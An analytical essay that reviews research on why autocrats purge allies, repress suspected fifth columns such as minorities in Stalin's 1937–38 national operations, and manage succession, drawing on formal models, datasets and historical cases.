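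Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin showed in 2008 that a ruling group can sometimes be stable even when some members could remove others. Suppose three men command 3, 4 and 5 brigades, and anyone with more than half of the brigades can destroy the rest. Any two of them could remove the third. But the stronger of the two would then remove the weaker, so the weaker refuses to take part and all three survive. If the man with 5 brigades dies, the man with 4 can remove the man with 3. *Reshuffles or Dismissals?* (Baturo and Olar, 2026) cites this work to explain why losing one important member can destabilise a whole coalition. Members may therefore be alarmed by a purge even if they disliked its victim.

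Svolik argued that secrecy lets rulers purge their allies, because allies cannot respond to a purge they don't notice. Sudduth (2016), in *Strategic Logic of Elite Purges in Dictatorships*, objects that most purges are public. Saddam Hussein typically announced the names of suspected officers and had them executed in front of their colleagues, and Kim Jong Un of North Korea dismissed his powerful uncle at a party meeting. Sudduth argues instead that rulers get away with purges by choosing when to carry them out.

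### Purging while the elite is weak

Sudduth's model has two periods and two players, a ruler and an elite with access to armed force. It uses four quantities:

- p1 is the chance that a coup would succeed now.
- p2 is the chance that it would succeed later if the ruler did not purge anyone.
- π is the elite's prize from a successful coup, as a share of everything there is to divide. It is less than 1 because fighting is wasteful.
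- k is the cost of purging.

The ruler first chooses how hard to purge, c. A purge takes time to work because dismissed officers keep their friends in the army for a while, so it doesn't change the chance that an immediate coup succeeds, p1. It does reduce the chance that a later coup succeeds, from p2 to p2/(1 + c). The elite sees the purge and either launches a coup or waits. If it waits, the ruler later offers it just enough to prevent a coup, which is πp2/(1 + c).

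A coup now is worth πp1 to the elite, so it will tolerate a purge as long as c is no greater than p2/p1 − 1. The ruler goes exactly that far:

c* = p2/p1 − 1.

He does this only if p1 is at most p2 and the purge saves him at least as much as it costs, which means k is at most π(p2 − p1).

Suppose a coup has a 20% chance of success now and would have a 50% chance later without a purge, and the prize is 0.8. The ruler then chooses a purge intensity of c* = 1.5, which cuts the later chance from 50% to 20% and the share he must give the elite from 40% to 16%. The elite accepts this because a coup now is also worth only 16%. If he purged harder, with c = 4, waiting would be worth only 8% to the elite, and it would attempt a coup immediately.

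The table keeps the later chance at 50% and the prize at 0.8, and includes the assumption that the ruler loses 10% of the total by carrying out a purge.

| Chance of a successful coup now | Hardest purge the elite tolerates (c) | Elite's later share after that purge | Ruler's saving | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4 | 8% | 32% | Purge |
| 20% | 1.5 | 16% | 24% | Purge |
| 40% | 0.25 | 32% | 8% | No purge, because it costs too much |
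| 50% | 0 | 40% | 0% | No purge |
| 60% | None | – | – | Immediate coup |

In the last row, the elite strikes even if the ruler leaves it alone, because it will be weaker later and he will then pay it less. In the model, he cannot buy the elite off in the first period.

The purge keeps the ruler's danger from rising later, but never reduces it below today's level. A ruler who expected to stay as safe as he is today, as in the fourth row, would therefore gain nothing by purging.

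The model describes gradual dismissals and does not cover mass killing, which could destroy the elite's power at once. Sudduth considers mass killing rare because a ruler needs complete control of the secret police to carry it out, and usually gets that control through earlier purges. The model may therefore explain how a ruler becomes able to kill his colleagues, but not why he would.

### Fear and opportunity

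To test the model, Sudduth needed to identify times when elites were weak, and she argues that they are weak just after a successful coup. Officers who dislike the new ruler have seen that enough armed men support him, so they expect a counter-coup to fail. In Sudan, Gaafar Nimeiry took power in a coup in 1969 and within months dismissed three of the officers who had put him there. One of them, Major el Atta, later tried to overthrow him, but other officers refused to join, and Nimeiry had him executed. The ruler's advantage fades over time because the coup becomes a less reliable guide to what officers currently think.

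Sudduth collected news reports of military purges under 438 leaders in 111 countries from 1969 to 2003. Leaders carried out purges in 320 of the 3,200 leader-years. Those who had taken power by coup were less likely than others to fall to a coup during roughly their first three years, and more likely to purge during roughly their first six years. By contrast, leaders who had come to power in other ways were most at risk of a coup at the start, and least likely to purge then.

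Revenge on the losing side does not fully explain these results. Sudduth left out the punishment of officers who had fought against the coup, and the pattern remained when she also excluded purges of people connected with the old government. Coups might also bring unusually violent people to power, but she argues that this would not explain why the difference fades. That is only a partial answer, because a violent ruler might purge whenever he could get away with it and stop when the elite recovered, which would put his purges in the same years as those of a calculating ruler.

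Sudduth also estimated the risk of a coup in each year and compared it with that country's usual level. When the risk was unusually low, purges were more likely and reached higher ranks. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because her risk estimates depend partly on how the ruler took power and how long he had ruled, so the test partly repeats the earlier one.

If Sudduth is right, rulers purge their allies when they fear a future coup but are temporarily safe from one. More fear then need not mean more cruelty. A ruler who fears a coup next month may leave his generals alone, while one who fears a coup in five years may remove them now. This could help explain why Stalin destroyed the party elite in 1937 and not in 1930, when he was weaker. But the explanation works only if he expected the elite to regain its strength. He might have expected this because war was approaching, though his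 control of the party showed no sign of weakening.

*Purging Militaries*, which presents Sudduth's later and larger dataset, reports that among military and rebel leaders, those who survived for more than ten years arrested, jailed or killed officers more often than the rest. Perhaps rulers need to consolidate their power before they can use violence against officers, or perhaps people who are good at surviving are also good at violence from the beginning. The data cannot distinguish between these explanations. Frequent purges also don't necessarily indicate a murderous ruler. King Hussein of Jordan is among the leaders with more than seven purges, along with Amin and Saddam Hussein.

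In the same dataset, governments that had purged more than 100 officers at once in the previous five years killed fewer unarmed civilians, although they were no less likely to kill at least some. Smaller purges had no clear effect. A large purge may leave units too disorganised or resentful to carry out a massacre.

### Founders and fellow plotters

A ruler who acted only on fear of a coup would remove the people most able to launch one. Goldring and Matthews tested this in *To Purge or Not to Purge?* (2021), using the careers of 572 members of the top ruling bodies of 16 autocracies between 1922 and 2020. They expected founders, the members in place when the regime began, to be the most dangerous. Founders bargain for their posts when the ruler needs them most, fill new ministries with their own supporters, and often know each other from the struggle for power. Later members depend more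 on the ruler who promoted them.

| | Founders | Later members |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 145 | 427 |
| Purged | 46 (32%) | 45 (11%) |
| Of these: no further punishment | 12 | 16 |
| Exiled | 9 | 1 |
| Jailed | 23 | 8 |
| Executed | 2 | 20 |

Rulers purged founders three times as often but rarely executed them. Goldring and Matthews argue that prison is the safest way to deal with a dangerous colleague. In Angola in the 1970s, President Agostinho Neto expelled his former interior minister, Nito Alves, from the party's ruling body but left him free. Alves then attempted a coup in which his men killed seven hostages from the elite. Leon Trotsky used his exile to campaign against Stalin. Execution prevents a purged colleague from doing either, but it frightens the survivors. In Equatorial Guinea, Francisco Macías Nguema had ten of the twelve ministers in his first cabinet murdered, according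 to one estimate. His nephew, fearing he would be next, overthrew and executed him in 1979.

Goldring and Matthews write in *The Logic of Autocratic Purges* that Xi Jinping's treatment of Bo Xilai, a former regional party chief imprisoned in 2013, is more typical of purges than Kim Jong Un's execution of his uncle that year.

The small number of executed founders suggests that rulers killed strategically, because rulers who killed mainly for revenge or pleasure would have been tempted to kill their strongest rivals. But rulers might also have spared founders out of loyalty to old comrades. The figures probably understate the killing because they record only punishments within three years of a person's removal. They would not count Grigory Zinoviev as executed, for example, because he lost his seat in the Soviet Politburo in 1926 and was shot in 1936. The evidence that rulers preferred to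 imprison founders is also clearer when the alternative is execution. After allowing for other differences, Goldring and Matthews found only weak evidence that rulers chose prison over simple dismissal for founders, and none that they chose it over exile.

They also found little evidence that rulers removed founders mainly in a regime's early years. This may not conflict with Sudduth's results, because her finding about early purges applied only to rulers who had taken power by coup, and many of these 16 regimes began in other ways.

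A later study, Goldring and Matthews's *Brothers in Arms No Longer* (2023), covers only regimes that began with a coup. Among 289 members of 32 ruling bodies, the new rulers purged 17% of the military and security figures who had been leading plotters, but only 3.5% of those who had played a minor part or none. A plotter has already shown that he is willing to overthrow a ruler. The new rulers also purged 14% of the civilians who had not been leading plotters, perhaps because a ruler from the army could manage without them. Only one of the nine leading civilian plotters was purged, contrary to the study's prediction that they would be in the most danger.

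Allies can exploit a ruler's fear, as Saddam Hussein did in Iraq. Ahmed Hassan al-Bakr seized power in 1968 with two other senior officers, Hardan al-Tikriti and Salih Ammash. Saddam, who had played only a small part in the coup, persuaded al-Bakr that al-Tikriti was plotting against him. Al-Bakr sent al-Tikriti into exile, where an assassin killed him a year later, and then removed Ammash by making him an ambassador. These purges removed two of the men best placed to stop Saddam, who replaced al-Bakr in 1979.

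### The precedent of killing a rival

Killing a rival can also endanger a ruler by setting an example for whoever replaces him. *The Killing Game* (Egorov and Sonin, 2005) models a series of contests for a throne in which the winner can execute the loser or spare him. A spared loser will compete for the throne again, so execution gives the winner a quiet period. But a winner who has killed risks execution himself if he later loses.

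Suppose, as a simplified example, that a spared rival has a 30% chance of taking the throne, and other contenders have a 20% chance whatever happens to him. Whoever takes the throne will kill a ruler who killed his rival and spare one who did not. A merciful ruler then has a 44% chance of losing the throne but will survive. A ruler who kills his rival has only a 20% chance of losing the throne but will die if he does. A ruler should therefore show mercy if losing his life would be more than 1.2 times as bad for him as losing the throne.

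Egorov and Sonin predict more killing where there are few potential contenders. In the example, if the others had only a 5% chance of deposing the ruler instead of 20%, killing the rival would make him almost safe. He would then spare the rival only if losing his life would be at least 5.7 times as bad as losing the throne.

This restraint depends on successors who reward mercy. If they kill every fallen ruler, sparing a rival only puts the ruler in more danger. The punishments that often follow a coup may therefore make the next ruler more frightened and more violent.

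In another model, Egorov and Sonin find that repression reduces the threat to a ruler but gives him more to lose. He therefore favors loyalty over competence when he chooses subordinates, and his decisions get worse. Repression and bad decisions then reinforce each other.

### Moving allies instead of removing them

Rulers can also weaken their allies by moving them between posts. Baturo and Olar compared these reshuffles with dismissals in the cabinets of 402 autocratic leaders between 1967 and 2020. In a typical year, a ruler dismissed about one in seven top officials and reshuffled about as many. Dismissals increased the ruler's risk of losing office, while reshuffles reduced it.

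Frequent dismissals warn the remaining officials that they may be next, whereas a reshuffle separates an official from his supporters but lets him keep his income and status. Alexander Lukashenko of Belarus had eight heads of the security police between 1994 and 2020. He gave seven of them other posts, including ambassadorships and jobs running state companies, and the eighth retired.

Secure rulers may find it easier to keep their officials. Baturo and Olar controlled for coup attempts, institutions and several measures of a ruler's strength, but they acknowledge that their data cannot prove causation. Their cabinet data also count officials who retired or died as dismissed. The results do not contradict Sudduth's, since one purge at the right moment may protect a ruler even if constant dismissals endanger him. Mobutu Sese Seko of Zaire used both methods, eliminating potential rivals in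 bloody purges early in his rule and then reshuffling his cabinet about 60 times.

If reshuffles work as well as these results suggest, many rulers who purged their allies had a less cruel alternative. A ruler in Hafez al-Assad's position had less choice, because a rival with four loyal brigades can refuse a new post.

### Mass purges

Stalin's purges also reached large numbers of ordinary party members and officials who had no means of staging a coup. In *Mass Purges*, Montagnes and Wolton (2019) explain such campaigns as a way to hold subordinates to account. A ruler cannot watch thousands of officials closely, but the threat of a purge can make them work harder and help him decide whom to replace.

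*Mass Purges* distinguishes mild purges, in which it is clear who will lose their jobs, from violent ones, in which no level of performance guarantees safety. More violence always makes officials perform better but does not always improve the quality of those who remain.

One possible reason is that fear hides the differences between officials. Suppose a ruler has 500 committed officials and 500 opportunists. Under a mild threat, 80% of the committed officials meet their targets but only 20% of the opportunists do. If he removes the 500 who fail, he gets rid of 400 opportunists and 100 committed officials. Under a threat of death, the opportunists work as hard as the committed officials, and 80% of each group succeed. Opportunists now make up half of those who succeed and half of those who fail, so the ruler has no more reason to trust the officials who succeed than those who fail.

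Anti-corruption campaigns can have a similar problem. Using a related model, Wolton, Wang and Lützenrath find in *Can Mass Purges Root out Corruption?* that a mass purge always increases the proportion of corrupt officials if the ruler can detect corruption so easily that nobody steals during the campaign. Corrupt officials may have more to gain from staying in office, since they can steal again later, so they may work harder to survive the purge.

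In these models, a ruler uses a mass purge to get more work out of his subordinates, not because he fears losing power. He could have this motive even if he were perfectly safe from his colleagues, provided he still needed his subordinates' work.

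## War scares and mass repression before any revolt

Purges mostly strike people who work for the ruler, while preventive repression, which targets people for what they might do, can strike entire populations that have had little to do with him. War makes preventive repression more likely because governments fear a fifth column, people inside the country who they believe are ready to help a foreign enemy. The phrase dates from the Spanish Civil War, when one of Franco's generals reportedly boasted in 1936 that four columns of troops were advancing on Madrid and a fifth was waiting inside the city.

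### Why a ruler might strike first

Suppose a ruler thinks there is a 2% chance that a minority near the border will help an invader. If it did, he would probably fall, which he counts as a loss of 1,000. Leaving the minority alone gives him an expected loss of 20. If deporting it would mean a loss of only 15, in trains, soldiers and lost harvests, he will deport it, even though he believes it would almost certainly have stayed loyal. He counts the deportees' suffering as a loss only if he cares about it.

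The minority can promise to stay loyal, but the ruler has no reason to rely on that promise, because an invasion would change the minority's incentives. He has the same problem with his generals, except that they can fight back. Good behaviour by the minority does little to reassure him, since a real fifth column would also behave well until the enemy arrived. And an unarmed minority is easier to crush now than when a foreign army is coming to its aid.

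This reasoning fails if the ruler overestimates the danger. If the true chance were 0.2%, his expected loss from leaving the minority alone would be only 2, and deporting it would not be worthwhile even from his own point of view. Police who make their careers by catching spies are unlikely to correct his estimate.

Repression can also create the enemies an autocrat feared. Suppose he deports half of a minority, which would cut the danger from 2% to 1%, but the deportations anger the rest and make them three times as dangerous. The danger is now 3%, and he has a stronger reason to deport everyone who is left. Soviet officials reasoned in much this way about the Koreans in 1937.

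### The Soviet border peoples

In the 1920s the Soviet Union gave even small minorities their own territories, schools and officials. Martin (1998), in *The Origins of Soviet Ethnic Cleansing*, explains that this policy was partly aimed abroad. If Ukrainians did well in Soviet Ukraine, those in Poland might come to prefer Soviet rule. But the same cross-border ties could also carry Polish influence into Soviet Ukraine. Józef Piłsudski, who seized power in Poland in 1926, began courting Polish Ukrainians too. When Soviet Ukraine fell short of its grain quota in 1932, Stalin blamed Piłsudski's agents and wrote in a private letter that "we may lose Ukraine".

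Suspicion then spread to what Martin calls diaspora nationalities, minorities such as Poles, Germans and Finns who had ties to their people's own state abroad. Many had tried to emigrate during collectivisation. In 1933–34 a campaign in Germany sent food parcels and money to starving Soviet Germans, which Soviet officials called "Hitler help". In 1934 the Politburo closed off a strip of land along the western border, officially 7.5 km deep but up to 90 km near Leningrad. Early the next year, the police deported about 41,650 people from the border districts of two Ukrainian regions. Germans and Poles made up 57% of the deportees but only a few per cent of the local population. By the end of 1936 the police had removed about half of the Germans and Poles in Ukraine's border regions and 30% of the Finns in the Leningrad region.

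In the Far East, fear of Japan delayed similar measures. The government had planned to move 88,000 Koreans away from the border but dropped the plan in 1931, apparently because Japan, which ruled Korea, might have treated the move as grounds for war. The foreign ministry opposed new border controls there until July 1937. In August, Stalin proposed deporting 44,023 Koreans from twelve districts. The official decree, issued three days later, covered 135,343 people in twenty-three districts.

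In September a deputy head of the NKVD, V. V. Chernyshev, asked permission to deport the few thousand who would remain. Koreans had strong family ties, he wrote, so those left behind would be "rich soil for the Japanese to work on". Martin sees this way of thinking as important to the growth of Soviet terror in general: officials had injured some Koreans and so assumed that all Koreans were now enemies. By the end of October the police had sent 171,781 people to Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan.

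The Korean deportation did not include mass executions. The government even moved a Korean teacher-training school, publishing house and newspaper to Central Asia. Fear of a fifth column alone therefore can't explain why the NKVD was shooting Poles and Germans in the same months.

### Killing without limits

Order 00485 of 11 August 1937 started the operation against Poles and became the model for the others. It was supposed to destroy the Polish Military Organisation, an underground group from the First World War that had stopped operating in Ukraine in 1921. The NKVD was to arrest Polish refugees, political émigrés, former prisoners of war and the "most active" nationalists in Polish districts. In October it added all Poles with ties to Polish consulates, a category that could fit almost anyone. By 1938 it was arresting Poles simply for being Polish. Further decrees covered Germans, Latvians,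 Finns, Estonians, Greeks, Iranians and several other groups.

Order 00447, the larger operation that began at about the same time, set a limit for every region, but the national operations had none. After his own arrest, Yezhov told interrogators that he had therefore ordered local chiefs to arrest as many people as possible. Gregory and colleagues found no record of any official attempt to check whether the victims were innocent, because ethnicity alone established guilt. In the national operations, panels of two or three officials convicted 335,513 people and sentenced 247,157 of them (74%) to death, compared with about half under Order 00447.

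The table compares arrests in four of the operations with the size of each nationality in the 1926 census. The figures come from Kotliartchouk (2024), in *Understanding Stalin's Terror against Western Minorities*.

| Operation | Population in 1926 | Arrested | Executed | Arrests as a share of population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polish | 782,334 | 139,815 | 111,071 | 18% |
| German | 1,238,549 | 56,787 | 41,898 | 5% |
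| Latvian | 141,703 | 17,851 | 13,444 | 13% |
| Finnish (population includes Karelians) | 398,998 | over 12,000 | 9,078 | 3% |

The shares are only approximate, because populations had changed by 1937 and each operation also caught people of other nationalities. Victim counts also differ. The Dmitriev Affair's *The Great Terror, 1937-1938* gives 22,353 arrests and 16,575 executions for the Latvian operation, based on 2021 research.

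These shares do not match the military danger each country posed. Germany was by far the strongest of the four, but the police arrested Poles at about four times the rate of Germans. They arrested Latvians, whose homeland had about two million people, at almost three times the German rate. Geography may explain part of the difference, since many Soviet Germans lived far inland on the Volga and the German operation was concentrated in the borderlands.

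### Foreign ties or ethnicity

Historians disagree about whether Soviet leaders attacked these minorities as possible allies of hostile states or simply because of their ethnicity. The choice of nationalities supports the first view. Martin found no decrees against Jews, Assyrians or Roma, none of whom had a concentrated community just across the border.

Swedes did have a foreign homeland, but it was neutral and on good terms with Moscow. Kotliartchouk estimates that about 500 Swedes escaped the terror, many by going home with their embassy's help, while the NKVD arrested about 200. Most of the 200 had taken Soviet citizenship, so the embassy could do little for them. The police also counted Finnish-speaking Swedes in Soviet Karelia as Finns and arrested them in the Finnish operation, although they had never lived in Finland.

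The location and background of the victims fit the security explanation less well. In Kotliartchouk's review of the debate, Andrey Savin points to large-scale terror against Germans in Siberia, far from any German or Polish army. Eva Toulouze makes a similar point about the Finno-Ugric intellectuals of the Volga region, and concludes that the leadership feared ethnicity itself. Vladimir Khaustov and Lennart Samuelson add that many victims were poor and barely literate, and that regional NKVD branches knew they had no solid grounds for charging them with espionage.

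In the Polish operation, the police arrested Belarusian and Ukrainian Catholics as well as Poles, although *The Polish Operation*, published by Poland's Institute of National Remembrance, calls the operation genocide and says nationality was the only criterion. The police applied the German operation even more broadly. In the Perm region, only 390 of the 4,142 people they arrested in it were German. A panel in the Stalino region of Ukraine sentenced a Ukrainian who had been a prisoner of war in Germany and had a German wife, along with several people who had no connection to Germany.

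Without an upper limit, local officers had an incentive to include doubtful cases, and some officials had their own aims. Marc Junge and Daniel Müller found that Georgia's leaders used the operations to weaken local minorities, especially the Abkhazians. The most plausible account combines the two views. Fear of particular foreign states largely determined which nationalities the leadership attacked, and the police then used ethnicity, or any foreign connection, in place of evidence.

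### Spain and the approach of war

In *The Objectives of the Great Terror, 1937–1938*, Khlevnyuk (1995) argues that Stalin expected war soon and wanted to destroy a potential fifth column before it came. War had threatened the Soviet Union before, so fear of it does not by itself explain why the killing began in 1937. The Spanish Civil War, which Stalin followed closely, seemed to show the danger of a fifth column, because reports from Spain were full of spies, betrayal and quarrels behind the Republican lines. *The Great Terror*, a chapter published by the Hoover Institution, likewise says Stalin was preparing for war from 1937 and trying to deprive the fifth column of its social base.

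This explanation helps explain why Stalin turned to mass repression in 1937, when he seemed secure, because an invasion was one of the few things that could still have removed him. Stalin said that it takes a thousand people to build a bridge and one to destroy it.

On Whitewood's account of the army purge, Stalin killed so many of his own commanders while preparing for war because he thought he was removing a fifth column from the army. But the violence of the Terror massively weakened the Soviet Union, according to The Conversation's *What Stalin’s Great Terror can tell us about Russia today*.

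The date the operations stopped also fits poorly with a security motive. Stalin ended them in November 1938, weeks after the Munich agreement gave Hitler part of Czechoslovakia, when war was closer than in the summer of 1937. He may have thought the police had finished the job. But when Germany invaded in 1941, he deported the Volga Germans to Siberia and Kazakhstan instead of having them shot. If deportation was enough during an actual invasion, it is hard to argue that security had required mass executions four years earlier.

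Vyacheslav Molotov, Stalin's closest deputy, claimed in old age that the terror was why the country had no fifth column during the war. But hundreds of thousands of Soviet citizens served with the German forces. Their numbers make his claim hard to accept, though they don't prove that the terror failed, since many joined to escape starvation in prisoner-of-war camps.

### Armenians and Japanese Americans

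In early 1915 Russia had just badly defeated the Ottoman Empire in the Caucasus. Some Armenians were fighting on the Russian side, and in April Armenians in the city of Van took up arms against Ottoman forces. The Ottoman government treated all Armenians as a fifth column and deported them. Most of the deportees died in massacres or from starvation and exposure. Estimates of the dead commonly range from 600,000 to 1.5 million.

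Security might explain why the government wanted Armenians away from the front, but not why officials also deported them from towns hundreds of kilometres behind it or had defenceless people killed on the way. Russia, another autocracy in the same war, removed about 800,000 of its own Jewish and German subjects from areas near the front, according to Martin. The Russian army treated them brutally but did not try to exterminate them.

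Democracies can have the same fear. After Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941, the United States Army removed about 120,000 people of Japanese descent from the West Coast, and the government confined them in camps. About two-thirds were American citizens. General John DeWitt, who directed the removal, argued that the lack of sabotage so far was a disturbing sign that it was coming. By that reasoning, nothing the internees did could have cleared them. In the early 1980s, a federal commission found that military necessity had not justified the policy and blamed racial prejudice, war hysteria and a failure of political leadership.

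Democratic institutions limited the internment but did not prevent it. It was popular, and the Supreme Court upheld the removal in 1944. But the government allowed many internees to leave for jobs and colleges inland, and the Court ruled in December 1944 that the government could not keep holding citizens it accepted as loyal. American officials who ordered killings would have had to answer to judges, newspapers and voters, which Yezhov did not have to do.

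Economic need also protected people. Hawaii was closer to Japan than California was, and more than a third of its inhabitants were of Japanese descent, but the authorities there interned only one or two thousand of them. The islands could not have functioned without the labour of the rest.

### How often governments repress in advance

*Draining the Sea* (Valentino, Huth and Balch-Lindsay 2004) examined 147 wars between 1945 and 2000 to find out when governments and armies commit mass killing, defined as intentionally causing the deaths of at least 50,000 noncombatants within five years. Mass killing was significantly more likely in guerrilla wars, especially if the guerrillas had strong civilian support or posed a serious military threat. Guerrillas depend on villagers for food, shelter and information, so an army that cannot find the fighters may attack the villagers instead. Such killing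 is only partly preventive because, although many of the victims have done nothing, the revolt has already begun.

In *Contagious Rebellion and Preemptive Repression*, Danneman and Ritter (2014) found that governments violated human rights more as civil war became more common in nearby countries. They argue that rulers expect rebellion to spread and repress their own people before it does. But refugees and weapons also cross borders, so some of these governments may have been reacting to trouble that had already reached them.

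Using data from 1976 to 2000, Nordås and Davenport (2013) found in *Fight the Youth* that governments were more repressive in countries with a youth bulge, an unusually large share of young people, even after allowing for how much protest took place. This suggests that these governments were responding to what young people might do, although a country may have little protest because its government has already frightened people. Both studies measure repression in general, so they support the claim that rulers repress in advance but provide little evidence about when rulers kill in advance.

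Rulers can also accuse people of being a fifth column without believing it, so public speeches about traitors are weak evidence of fear. *Enemies Within* (2022), a collection edited by Harris Mylonas and Scott Radnitz, studies how politicians use the accusation, including against domestic opponents. Stalin's private letter about Ukraine is better evidence of fear, because he had less reason to feign it to a single reader.

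### Xinjiang and Iran

In 2017 China began detaining Uyghurs and other Muslims en masse in the region of Xinjiang for "re-education". Outside estimates commonly reach a million people or more. The change in policy is often explained by ethnic unrest and a new regional party leader. *Counterterrorism and Preventive Repression* (Greitens, Lee and Yazici 2020) argues that foreign contacts also mattered. Between 2014 and 2016, Uyghur links with militant groups in Southeast Asia and the Middle East turned from a theoretical risk into a real one. Chinese leaders also came to think that the country's Muslims were more open to recruitment than previously believed, and tried to "inoculate" them.

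This explains the timing well, but the scale less so. At most a few thousand Uyghurs had joined militants abroad, so the authorities detained hundreds of people for each known fighter. The authorities also had far better surveillance than Stalin's police, and according to Greitens's earlier theory, good information should make repression more selective. In Xinjiang they still punished people collectively, though mainly through detention rather than execution.

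Iran had clear evidence of infiltration in June 2025, when Israeli agents inside the country helped prepare the attacks that began a twelve-day war. In August the Iranian police announced that they had arrested 21,000 suspects during the war, about 260 of them for suspected espionage. Even if all 260 were spies, they made up little more than 1% of the arrests. Some of the others were probably ordinary criminal suspects. The government also sped up the mass expulsion of Afghan migrants, some of whom officials accused of working for Israel. Most of the people who suffered because of the infiltration had no part in it.

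### Why most feared minorities survive

Governments distrust minorities far more often than they massacre them. The Soviet census of 1926 counted 188 ethnic groups, and the main national operations targeted about a dozen of them. Scott Straus argued in *Retreating from the Brink* (2012) that research on mass violence focuses too much on what drives leaders towards it and too little on what restrains them.

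In *Making and Unmaking Nations* (2015), Straus compares Rwanda and Sudan, where he finds that governments committed genocide, with Côte d'Ivoire, Mali and Senegal, which had armed conflicts but no genocide. He attributes much of the difference to how early leaders defined the nation. If they had described it as belonging to many peoples, later leaders found it harder to treat one of those peoples as an enemy to destroy.

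The Soviet Union is a hard case for this explanation, because few states have committed themselves so fully to ethnic diversity. Martin notes that it kept promoting most of its nationalities while destroying others. Official respect for minorities did little to protect Poles and Latvians once the leadership connected them with hostile states.

Foreign governments sometimes gave minorities more protection. Moscow put off deporting Soviet Koreans until 1937 because it feared Japan's reaction. When the NKVD began arresting Iranians, Iran's government protested and took action against Soviet citizens in Iran. The NKVD executed a much smaller share of the people it convicted in the Iranian operation than in the Polish one. Iran's response may not have been the reason, since sentences were generally milder in the south and Poland's protests did not save the Poles.

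## Ageing rulers and the choice of a successor

An autocrat who defeats every plot, revolt and invasion will still grow old and die. His supporters have to plan for his death, and their plans can make them dangerous to him long before he dies.

### The crown-prince problem

Supporters stay loyal partly because they expect the ruler to go on rewarding them. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2018), in *Political Loyalty and Leader Health*, explain how illness weakens that expectation. If h is the chance that the ruler survives into the next period, a loyal supporter keeps his place with probability

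h + (1 − h) × W/S.

A loyal supporter keeps his place if the ruler lives. If the ruler dies, the successor needs W supporters from a selectorate of S, so the supporter's chance of being chosen is W/S. In the rigged-election autocracy described earlier, W/S is only 0.1%, so if the ruler has a 50% chance of surviving, the supporter has only about a 50% chance of keeping his place, and a rival's offer becomes more tempting.

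An heir whom the supporters trust can restore their loyalty. If they think there is an 80% chance that he would keep them, a loyal supporter's chance of keeping his position rises from 50% to 90%. But the heir takes power when the ruler dies, so he has a reason to hasten the death, and his position gives him the allies and money to do it. The political scientist John Herz named this the crown-prince problem in 1952. A ruler who names no heir, however, risks a struggle over the succession that may start while he is still alive.

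The economist Gordon Tullock argued in 1987 that a young son is the safest heir, because he can expect a long reign even if he waits. Suppose a ruler is 55, everyone expects to live to 70, and an heir who attempts a coup has a 50% chance of taking the throne and otherwise dies. A son of 25 will rule for 30 years if he waits. A coup would give him an average of 22.5 years (half of 45), so he is better off waiting. A brother of 50 will rule for only 5 years if he waits. A coup would give him an average of 10 years (half of 20), so he is better off attempting one.

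*Last step to the throne* (Zhou, 2023) models the relationship between a ruler and an heir, and finds that conflict is most likely in the middle of it. Over time, the heir quietly builds up power and the ruler becomes less willing to tolerate it, but a ruler close to death has little to gain from finding a new heir.

Naming an heir also disappoints everyone else who hoped to rule. *Coup Risk and Designated Successors in Autocracies* (Sharman, 2023) gives the example of Robert Mugabe of Zimbabwe, who firmly established his wife as his successor. Her rivals could then take power only through a coup, and in 2017 the army removed Mugabe, who was 93.

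### Fixed rules in European monarchies

*Delivering Stability* (Kokkonen and Sundell, 2014) provides the best evidence on Tullock's argument. It compares 961 monarchs in 42 European states between 1000 and 1800. Some states practised primogeniture, in which the eldest son inherits. In others, the elite elected the monarch, usually from one royal family, or the throne passed to the ruler's eldest brother under agnatic seniority.

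| Succession rule | Monarchs | Deposed by domestic rivals | Average reign (years) | Average age gap to successor (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primogeniture | 451 | 16% | 21.6 | 22.3 |
| Election | 386 | 49% | 12.4 | 15.3 |
| Agnatic seniority | 124 | 57% | 9.1 | 9.6 |

Kokkonen and Sundell found that a monarch's risk of deposition at any given time was 63% lower under primogeniture than under election, after controlling for parliaments, religion, foreign threats and the age of the state. When they compared each state only with itself at other times, the risk was 66% lower under primogeniture than under election, but 2.6 times as high under seniority as under election. An obvious heir of about the ruler's own age therefore seems more dangerous to the ruler than no obvious heir.

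Strong kings may have been better able to impose primogeniture. The comparison within states reduces but does not remove this problem, and only 12 states changed their rule. Kokkonen and Sundell also counted a succession law only if it had produced at least one successor who lasted a year, so their data omit attempts at primogeniture that failed immediately. They also found that monarchs succeeded by brothers were about four times as likely to have been deposed as those succeeded by sons. That result is weaker evidence than it seems, because a usurper is unlikely to hand the throne to his victim's son.

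Relatives could protect a ruler as well as threaten him. *Blood Is Thicker than Water* (Kokkonen, Krishnarajan and colleagues, 2021) studied 27 European monarchies and found that relatives reduced a monarch's risk of deposition. Male relatives mainly protected him against challengers from outside the family. A king who killed his brothers could therefore be removing some of his best defenders.

### Ottoman fratricide

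For about two centuries, the Ottoman Empire had no formal order of succession. Sharman describes how the princes governed provinces and raced to the capital when their father died. The one who won over the court and the army became sultan and had his brothers killed. A law attributed to Mehmed II, who conquered Constantinople in 1453, allowed a new sultan to do this for the sake of public order. Mehmed III had nineteen of his brothers strangled in 1595, several of them small children.

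The Ottoman practice of new sultans killing their brothers is one of the clearest examples of cruelty that came with the position. Any surviving brother had a claim to the throne and good reason to fear the new sultan, so even a mild prince had to kill his brothers or risk civil war. Sons could be dangerous too. In 1553 Süleyman I, then 58, had his son Mustafa executed, who was popular with the army.

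The practice weakened after 1603, when Ahmed I became sultan at 13 and spared his brother Mustafa. Ahmed had no children yet, and killing Mustafa could have ended the dynasty. Mustafa succeeded him in 1617, and later sultans usually confined the princes in the palace and left the throne to the oldest male, though Murad IV still killed three of his brothers in the 1630s.

Domestic rivals removed only one of the seven sultans who reigned between 1451 and 1603. He was Bayezid II, whose son Selim forced him out in 1512. Of the fifteen sultans who came to the throne between 1617 and 1807, they removed eight (53%), close to the rate under seniority in Europe. This was partly because the janissaries, the sultan's infantry, had become more involved in politics. The new order of succession also contributed, because it left a living prince in the palace whom mutineers could put on the throne. Ottoman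 rulers killed fewer of their relatives even as they became less secure, which is hard to explain if insecurity alone determines how much a ruler kills.

### Succession rules in modern autocracies

Few modern dictators can rely on a rule of hereditary succession. *Hereditary Succession in Modern Autocracies* (Brownlee 2007) covers 258 non-monarchical autocrats since the Second World War. Elites accepted a ruler's son mainly where no party had previously chosen a leader. Where the ruler had risen through a party, his successor usually came from that party.

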